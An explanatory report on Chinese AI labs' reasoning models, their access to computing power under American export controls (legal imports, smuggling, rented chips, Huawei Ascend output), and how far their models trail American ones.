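# Chinese reasoning models and how far Chinese AI labs can compete with limited computing power

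## Reasoning models, computing power and the main Chinese labs

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Those released by Chinese AI companies trail the best American ones by a matter of months, though the companies work with roughly a tenth of the computing power. That lag is shorter than one would expect from a tenfold shortage of the industry's most expensive input.

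The computing power used for AI is called compute. People measure it either by the chips available to a lab or by the arithmetic operations those chips perform. One addition or multiplication is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, so a thousand tokens make about 750 words of English. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) of a million tokens, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

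Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each incoming token, the model does many multiplications and additions with these numbers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a scale that Chinese models reached only recently. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes a rapid move away from the billion-parameter models of 2023 and 2024. Chang also calls parameters a primary measure of a model's capabilities, which is too simple. In September 2026 the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek replaced V4-Pro, the flagship of its first trillion-parameter generation, with a 552-billion-parameter model that it says performs better.

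The total also says little about running costs, because a parameter costs arithmetic only when a token passes through it. Most large Chinese models now use a design called mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. A layer holds many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The parameters that one token uses are its active parameters. For the 552-billion-parameter model, V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) gives 8 billion active parameters for a token of input and 16 billion for a token of output. Writing a token therefore involves about 3% of the model. (The different figures for input and output are a novelty of this design. Most mixture-of-experts models have a single figure.)

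The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per parameter, V4.1-Flash takes up 552 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes seven of them just to store the model.

### Pre-training and the factor of six

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes trillions of tokens of text and learns to predict each one from those before it. After "The capital of France is", an untrained model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "Paris", and adjusts every active parameter slightly to make that word more likely.

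The standard estimate of how much compute this takes is:

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input from the layer below and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Learning from the error then requires a backward pass through the network. Each layer calculates how the error depends on its parameters, which determines how to change them, and how the error depends on its inputs, which the layer below uses for its own correction. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, bringing the total to 6. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularized the rule in 2020. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length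 of the text, so it underestimates the computation needed for very long documents.

DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which the company built its first famous reasoning model, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a good rate in practice, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 260 years to train the model, and 2,000 chips would need about seven weeks if none had to wait for the others.

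### Why the chips need a cluster

That condition is why training clusters exist. A cluster is thousands or tens of thousands of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they work, in effect, as one machine. The network carries several kinds of traffic at once.

The lab usually runs many copies of the model in the cluster and feeds each a different batch of text. Each copy computes its own corrections to the parameters, and the copies must average these before the next step, or they would drift apart into different models. For a model the size of V4.1-Flash, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is about 1.1 terabytes, and a long run has many thousands of steps. Each copy is also too big for one chip, so engineers spread it over many, and those chips must exchange intermediate results during every prediction. Mixture-of-experts adds more traffic, since the expert that processes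 a token is often on another chip, and the token's data has to travel there and back at layer after layer.

Chips sit idle when the network connecting them is slow, so a thousand chips spread over ten cities are much less useful for pre-training than a thousand in one data centre. A count of the chips in a country can therefore overstate what its labs can do with them.

### Post-training, reasoning and compute at the time of answering

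Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating one complete attempt, called a rollout, requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Learning from the rollout takes additional compute. The factor of six is therefore not enough by itself to estimate the compute used in this stage.

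Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a lab can now improve a model without a new round of pre-training. In its launch post, Moonshot describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, spent on RL across hundreds of types of task. On the company's own test of long coding jobs, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Zhipu, another Beijing lab, did the same in August. According to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, GLM-5.3 keeps the pre-trained base of GLM-5.2 and owes its gains in coding and cybersecurity mainly to a larger post-training run. DeepSeek also credits larger-scale RL for part of V4.1-Flash's performance, but it changed the architecture and pre-training methods at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the RL contributed.

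RL also turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. An ordinary model asked whether 3,599 is a prime number may answer yes straight away. A reasoning model first writes out its working. It may try a few small divisors without success, then note that 3,599 is one less than 60 squared and so equals 59 × 61, before answering no. The working is made of tokens, like any other text, and generating each token takes compute.

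Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a request, as opposed to the computing power used to train it. Users can often choose how much the model uses. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) asked the model for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle at each of its three reasoning levels, low, medium and max. At Moonshot's price of $10 per million output tokens, a direct answer of 500 tokens costs half a cent, and one with 20,000 tokens of working costs 20 cents. With millions of users the difference adds up, and the chips that serve those users are not available for training.

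### The labs

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, *Fortune* commentator Mehran Gul (2026) contrasts an American frontier that is largely a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with a Chinese field of dozens of companies. He counts even DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as minor players beside the technology giants. They are minor in size, but much of the evidence on reasoning models comes from these three because they publish the most about what they build.

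DeepSeek grew out of a side project at High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund whose profits funded it for three years. It first took outside money in June 2026. 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地*, citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, reports that it raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested 20 billion yuan himself, and the internet company Tencent invested 10 billion. A state AI fund invested 1 billion but is the only outside investor with voting rights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, noted that by September there was talk of a second round and a stock market listing, on which DeepSeek had not commented publicly.

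The newest entry on DeepSeek's (2026) release list for developers is V4.1-Flash-1017, an update of 17 October. A larger model, V4.1-Pro, is on the way. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a post that a user uploaded to a Chinese news portal on 8 November, claims that DeepSeek had begun quietly testing V4.1-Pro on live traffic. The main evidence is that the existing service suddenly passed 32 of one developer's 50 private test tasks, up from 24. Something in the service had probably changed, but the higher score is weak evidence that it was running V4.1-Pro.

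Moonshot AI, which was founded in 2023 and had Alibaba as an early backer, makes the Kimi models. *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (李, 2026), a brief report in a Chinese business daily, dates the release of the company's latest model, K3.1 Pro, to the early hours of 24 October in Beijing. According to July headlines in the same newspaper, the company was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong while demand for Kimi K3 left it short of computing power.

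Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was spun off from Tsinghua University and is already listed in Hong Kong. It released the latest of its GLM models, GLM-5.4, to subscribers to its coding service on 23 November. Zhipu had published no parameter count or benchmark results at the time of TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), but an employee said in the article that the company had spent the previous three months increasing the model's size.

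Alibaba funds its Qwen models with income from its e-commerce and cloud businesses. With Qwen-3-Max-Preview in September 2025, it became one of the first Chinese companies to pass a trillion parameters. By November 2026 it was training the next generation of Qwen on chips it designed, according to a TechNode headline. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, became known for reasoning models with M1 and M2, two mixture-of-experts models from 2025. Seed, the research division of TikTok's owner ByteDance, draws on its parent company's advertising income. The Doubao chatbot runs on Seed's language models, and its video generator, Seedance, is among the strongest in the world.

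None of these companies can buy as much computing power as the largest American tech companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to American export controls on Nvidia's advanced chips and to the Chinese companies' more limited finances. It puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. DeepSeek's funding round would cover about four days of that spending.

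### Who releases the weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the best American ones are closed. DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. Zhipu promised the same license for GLM-5.2 in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to 财经网's *智谱推出最新一代旗舰模型GLM5.2* (2026). In August it released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Moonshot usually launches a model on its own service first. It promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and in early December Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked it the best open-weight model. MiniMax published the weights of both M1 and M2. Alibaba has opened many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025, closed.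 ByteDance has been the least open of the six. It has released smaller models, such as Seed-OSS-36B in August 2025, but not the ones behind Doubao.

Open models are easier to assess because outsiders can count their parameters and test them on their own machines. But outsiders still do not get the training data, and they have to rely on the lab's own account of how much compute the training used.

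In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the alarm over the proposal is exaggerated, because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. Others they cite worry more about the framework itself, because Beijing could tighten it later.

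### A short chronology

- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it trained largely with RL. A trial version, R1-Lite, had come out two months earlier.
- **24 April 2026:** DeepSeek releases a preview of V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters. The finished V4-Pro follows on 13 August.
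- **17 July 2026:** Moonshot launches Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and publishes the weights on 28 July.
- **24 October 2026:** Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same base model with more post-training.

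## How much computing power Chinese labs can use

Published comparisons of American and Chinese compute differ severalfold, mostly because they count different things. Some count only the chips in China, which leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and other countries. Each lab has only a share of the national total, and a training run uses only some of the lab's chips, because others are serving users or running experiments.

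By one count from early 2026, the chips in China are equivalent to about 1.8 million Nvidia H100s, and the chips Chinese companies can use are equivalent to 2.8 million. DeepSeek has the equivalent of perhaps 90,000. Training its V3 model would have needed 2,000 H100s for about seven weeks, which is roughly 2% of the computing power the company has now.

### Ten to one between the leading developers

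The figure of a tenth comes from *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 study by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They project an average of 1.37 million B300 equivalents of compute for the five largest American AI developers and 130,000 for the five largest Chinese developers, a ratio of about 10 to 1.

A B300 equivalent is any quantity of chips with the same 8-bit processing capacity as one Nvidia B300, a Blackwell-generation chip. 8-bit arithmetic uses numbers that take up one byte each. Most older estimates use H100 equivalents instead, and one B300 is worth about two and a half H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit capacity of an H100, so five of them make one B300 equivalent.

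Pilz and Khan estimate an 80% chance that the ratio is between 6 and 18.

The averages also hide large differences between companies. ByteDance's Seed division has about 350,000 B300 equivalents, more than half the total for the five Chinese developers. The other four average 75,000, and DeepSeek has about 35,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 1.8 million each, roughly five times as much as ByteDance and fifty times as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's ratio matters at least as much as the average, because its models are a large part of the reason people find the Chinese lag surprisingly small.

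Pilz and Khan also calculate the ratio by the user's nationality, which gives about 8 to 1, and by the chips' location, which gives about 11 to 1. The ratio by user is lower because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company, for example, counts towards China only in the comparison by user.

The ratio is only about 6 to 1 when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read data from their memory. A chip has to read the active parameters from memory to generate a token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Chinese labs have many chips that are slow at arithmetic but read memory quickly. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a B300 but only a fifth of its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. The shortage is therefore milder for generating text, including reinforcement learning rollouts, than for pre-training.

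Pilz and Khan argue for tighter export controls, but it isn't clear which way that would bias their numbers. An advocate of controls could cite a large gap as evidence that they work, or a small one as evidence that chips are getting past them.

### Other estimates

The most detailed independent count of China's computing power is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The article adds up every known source of supply, mostly to the end of 2025.

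| Source of compute | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the true 90% range is narrower if the errors are independent. The article compares the total with about 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide. If American companies could use the rest, their advantage would be about 6 to 1.

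A reader of the article pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit. The official figure is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit.

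ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, based on the number of chips needed to train and serve China's models. Corvino arrives at a minimum of 558,000 H100 equivalents, including about 128,000 for training. The estimate rises to 2.8 million if the whole stock of chips is assumed to do useful work only 20% of the time. ChinaTalk took the match between the two totals as a sign that both were roughly right. But assuming 40% utilization would have given 1.4 million, so the match is weak confirmation.

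Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) puts the gap at 6 or 7 to 1 in 2027 unless the United States enforces its controls much more strictly. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms, so the ratio counts a chip in Virginia rented by a Chinese company on both sides and leaves out an American lab's chips in Europe. Even so, the result falls within Pilz and Khan's interval. All of these estimates are consistent with a sixfold to eightfold national gap and a wider gap between the leading developers.

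### The export rules from 2022 to 2026

American export controls have shaped each source of Chinese labs' computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls.

- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports to China of AI chips above certain limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of links between chips. The limits cover Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links but almost the same arithmetic performance.
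- **October 2023:** BIS extends the restrictions to the A800 and H800. Nvidia replaces them with the H20, which is far slower at arithmetic but has fast memory.
- **December 2024:** New controls cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that most AI chips need.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and tightens the rules for foreign chip factories. In May the Trump administration announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule.
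- **April 2025:** Washington stops H20 sales. It allows them again that summer, but Beijing discourages purchases and Nvidia sells few.
- **December 2025:** Washington approves sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. BIS sets the license conditions in January 2026.
- **19 November 2026:** A rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres takes effect. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.
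- **23 November 2026:** The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist.

As of December 2026, Nvidia can't sell Blackwell chips to China and needs a license for each H200 sale. Chinese companies that were already renting chips abroad are in a transition period that ends in February 2027.

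### Earlier purchases and permitted sales

Legal imports came in waves that followed changes in the export rules. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese buyers acquired about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the rules were extended to those chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls the 2022 limits a specification error and credits the resulting chips with DeepSeek's rise. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed, so the 116,000 H800s added more 8-bit computing capacity than the A100s and A800s combined.

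China imported about 1.5 million H20s, more than any other AI chip. Together they have the arithmetic capacity of only 224,000 H100s, because each H20 has about 15% of an H100's capacity. But ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving models to users. In 2025, when the Institute for Progress was campaigning against further H20 sales, three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million of them, worth over $16 billion.

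The H200 could add much more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) cites reports that licenses allow each customer up to 75,000 chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, that many H200s would provide about as much computing power as 30,000 B300s, nearly as much as DeepSeek is thought to have in total. The Institute for Progress estimates that Blackwell clusters have only a 1.5-fold advantage over H200 clusters for training. A Chinese lab could therefore match an American cluster by spending 50% more, if it could get enough chips.

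So far, H200 exports have added little confirmed computing power in China. Exporters must certify to BIS that these sales won't make American customers wait longer for chips or use factory capacity that would have served them. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Beijing also reportedly urged some companies to pause their H200 purchases and buy Chinese chips instead. ChinaTalk left the orders out of its count because their regulatory status was still unresolved, and it remains unclear how many H200s have arrived since.

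Money is the second constraint, and it would remain even if Chinese labs were allowed to buy advanced chips. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips, though a hedge fund was paying all of DeepSeek's costs at the time. Matching OpenAI's 1.8 million B300 equivalents would cost about $70 billion for the chips, at roughly $40,000 each, before buildings and electricity.

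### Smuggled chips

Estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China have grown quickly. In May 2025, RAND wrote that even the highest estimates typically involved tens of thousands of chips. For 2024, ChinaTalk now uses a median estimate of 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's own simulation gives 312,000 H100 equivalents for 2025.

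The simulation draws a value for each unknown, such as the number of undetected smuggling operations, from a plausible range. It repeats this 200,000 times and reports the spread of totals. The result depends heavily on the ranges the researcher chooses. News of one alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the median from 240,000 to 312,000.

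The newest evidence suggests that these figures are too low. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including power for the rest of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. If many of the chips are Blackwells, which do more arithmetic per watt, the total in H100 equivalents is higher. The total would be at least twice ChinaTalk's median, though ChinaTalk's estimate ends in 2025.

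Some of the evidence is in public trade records. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the average price of these servers jumped in 2026 to between $350,000 and $450,000, which is what a server full of advanced AI chips costs. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If it were all eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that would be about 220,000 chips.

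Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legal ones. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk questions how well other engineers can repair a large cluster without Nvidia's help. Many of the chips may also be in small batches with different owners. Being split up hardly affects their use for answering users' questions, but it rules out using them together for a single large training run.

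### Rented chips

Rental is the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. The controls originally covered the sale of chips to China but not their use from China, so a Chinese company could rent Blackwells in a foreign data centre even though it could not buy them. ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100 equivalents comes mainly from large projects in Southeast Asia, especially a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance.

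King uses a different method and gets a range of 670,000 to about 9 million H100 equivalents, which is so wide that it mainly shows how uncertain the figure is. For the upper limit, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. King then subtracts the chips that went to China or to companies without a cloud business, those that American labs use, and several other groups, to estimate how many remain for rent worldwide. The lower limit is the sum of the deals that journalists have confirmed, and King considers a figure near it more likely.

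In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relayed a *South China Morning Post* forecast that Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s by the end of the year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Three weeks later BIS issued the rule on remote access. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

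*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes nearly 15,900 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, far fewer than a cluster for training a frontier model contains. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between several sites that work as one.

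The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license.

Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia has already told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have frozen loans for related projects. They also point out a gap in the rules, which still allow a Chinese company to build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

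The harm from losing rented chips depends on what the labs use them for. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can support large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong for a single big cluster. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data with one another but exchange very little with the engineers who supervise them, so controlling a run in one Johor building from Beijing doesn't slow it down. Delay is a serious obstacle only when a lab spreads one run over distant sites. China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger problem, as a reader pointed out in reply to ChinaTalk's article.

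### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

If foreign supply shrinks, Chinese labs will depend more on domestic chips. Huawei's Ascend line makes up about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's total for domestic chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second by number of chips, with about 470,000, but these are weak and add only 70,500 H100 equivalents.

Some of the "domestic" supply comes from abroad. Huawei obtained large numbers of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC despite the controls. RAND estimates that their combined computing power is equivalent to about a million H100s. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

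Huawei's new chips rely much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. American controls keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC therefore has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times to get fine detail, which is slow and makes errors more likely. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead until at least 2030.

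A less mature process also limits the size of the dies. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−defect density × die area). With one defect per five square centimetres, about 26% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 mm²) would be free of defects, compared with 45% of dies the size of those in its successor, the 950 (400 mm²). Epoch thinks Huawei chose the smaller size for this reason and accepted less computing power per chip.

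A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) constrains Huawei more than SMIC's capacity does. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while no more than 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies.

Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

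The shortage is visible in what Huawei makes. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, in four groups:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory of a kind found in phones and laptops;
- 430,000 of the older 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM;
- 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled HBM.

The slower memory in the 950PR could also come from Chinese factories, but only the 240,000 chips in the third group have Chinese HBM.

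The 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s in computing power. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Feith, a former American official, cites a lower estimate for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100 equivalents. The difference may partly depend on how much computing power one attributes to chips without HBM.

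Foreign chips matter so much to Chinese labs because, by either estimate, Huawei's annual output is at most one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Earlier imports, smuggling and rental keep the gap in usable compute near 10 to 1.

Epoch expects the shortage to ease little before 2029. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, mainly by putting more silicon into each package. That would bring the Ascend 970 close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 came out. CXMT's memory output should rise rapidly, but Nvidia is also getting more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory. In a deliberately optimistic calculation, where China's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia will probably make close to 100 million in 2028.

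### Training large models on Ascend

These comparisons use the chips' rated speed, but the speed a lab gets in practice also depends on software and networks. Training demands a lot of both because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

DeepSeek made the best-known failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to use them to train R2, the planned successor to R1. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

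Huawei itself has done better. *Pangu Ultra*, its technical report from April 2025, describes training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascends. The model is not a mixture-of-experts, so the pre-training formula uses the full parameter count. That gives 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. A month later Huawei reported on a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000 Ascends running at 30% of their rated speed, where 40% is a good rate on Nvidia chips.

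So Ascends can train a large language model, but Huawei's engineers have inside knowledge of the hardware, can rewrite the system software when something breaks, and have a commercial reason to publicize success. It is harder to tell whether an outside lab can do the same without losing months. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it had trained entirely on Ascends, but it is much smaller than Zhipu's flagship language models.

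Chinese chips seem to be coming into wider use. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already serve popular models and are starting to be used for training. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design. But in an article for Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

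Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72 chips. A new system, due at the end of 2026, is planned to connect 8,192. At that size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so data for a distant chip has to share crowded links. Mixture-of-experts models may suit this design, because their experts can be spread over many chips and most of the messages between them are tiny. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the design works, and no outside lab has yet described a frontier-scale training run on one of these systems.

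### Do the controls slow Chinese labs or speed up Chinese chips?

The controls clearly reduce the compute that Chinese labs have today, though their longer-term effect is disputed. Chinese companies buy restricted chips at a premium from smugglers and rent them in Malaysia, which they would not do if Huawei could meet their needs. King notes that the compute China itself owns will be less than 5% of the American total in 2026.

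Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies argue that banning chip sales to China creates the competitor the ban is meant to prevent. Chinese labs that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Their money then pays for Huawei to develop better chips, and their engineers find the faults in its software. Continued sales would keep the labs dependent on American chips, and Washington could use that dependence later.

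Part of this mechanism is real. Epoch AI, which is otherwise sceptical about Huawei's prospects, describes the same loop, in which labs short of compute optimize close to the hardware, Huawei improves CANN in response to their complaints, and the better software makes the next lab more willing to switch. Chinese labs also publish so much about their models that Huawei learns early what its chips will have to run. Epoch thinks the loop is in its early stages, since the labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

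The Institute for Progress replies that selling H200s would add to China's compute and do little to slow its chip industry. Beijing's behaviour supports this. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese officials reportedly told companies to hold back and buy domestic chips, so Huawei had a protected market whether or not the US allowed sales. The HBM shortage also weakens Huang's argument for the next few years. Memory supply limits Huawei's output, so extra customers can't increase it in 2027. They can encourage investment in Chinese memory factories, but those take years to build.

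Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much the gap depends on that investment. In one, Washington sells China access to American compute through large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 to 1 if China's chip production grows slowly, or to 3 to 1 if it grows fast. In the other, Washington enforces strict controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The gap reaches 12 to 1 in 2027, and by 2030 it is 17 to 1 if Chinese production grows slowly or 5 to 1 if it grows fast.

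Rhodium treats the growth of Chinese production as a separate uncertainty, but its numbers can also be used to test Huang's claim. If controls were the only reason for fast growth, and growth would be slow without them, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. So even on the assumption most favourable to Huang, strict controls would leave the United States no worse off in 2030 and well ahead in the years before. The disadvantage would come later, when China would have a large chip industry that no longer needed American suppliers.

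The choice therefore depends partly on how fast people expect AI to progress. Those who expect AI systems to start building their successors within a few years care most about the gap in 2027 and favour strict controls. Those who expect slower progress have more reason to worry about who supplies the world's chips in the 2030s. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios, because the White House is divided and fears Chinese retaliation.

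## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Measurements from 2026 put the lag at between just under two months and ten months, and those for a single model can differ more than threefold. Most of the spread comes from which tests people use and how they combine the scores. For released models, about five months is a reasonable middle value.

### Looking back and looking forward

The lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it, so it depends on the level chosen. The backward-looking lag measures how long ago the American frontier was at the level of the best Chinese model. The forward-looking lag measures how long a Chinese model takes to reach the level of the best American model.

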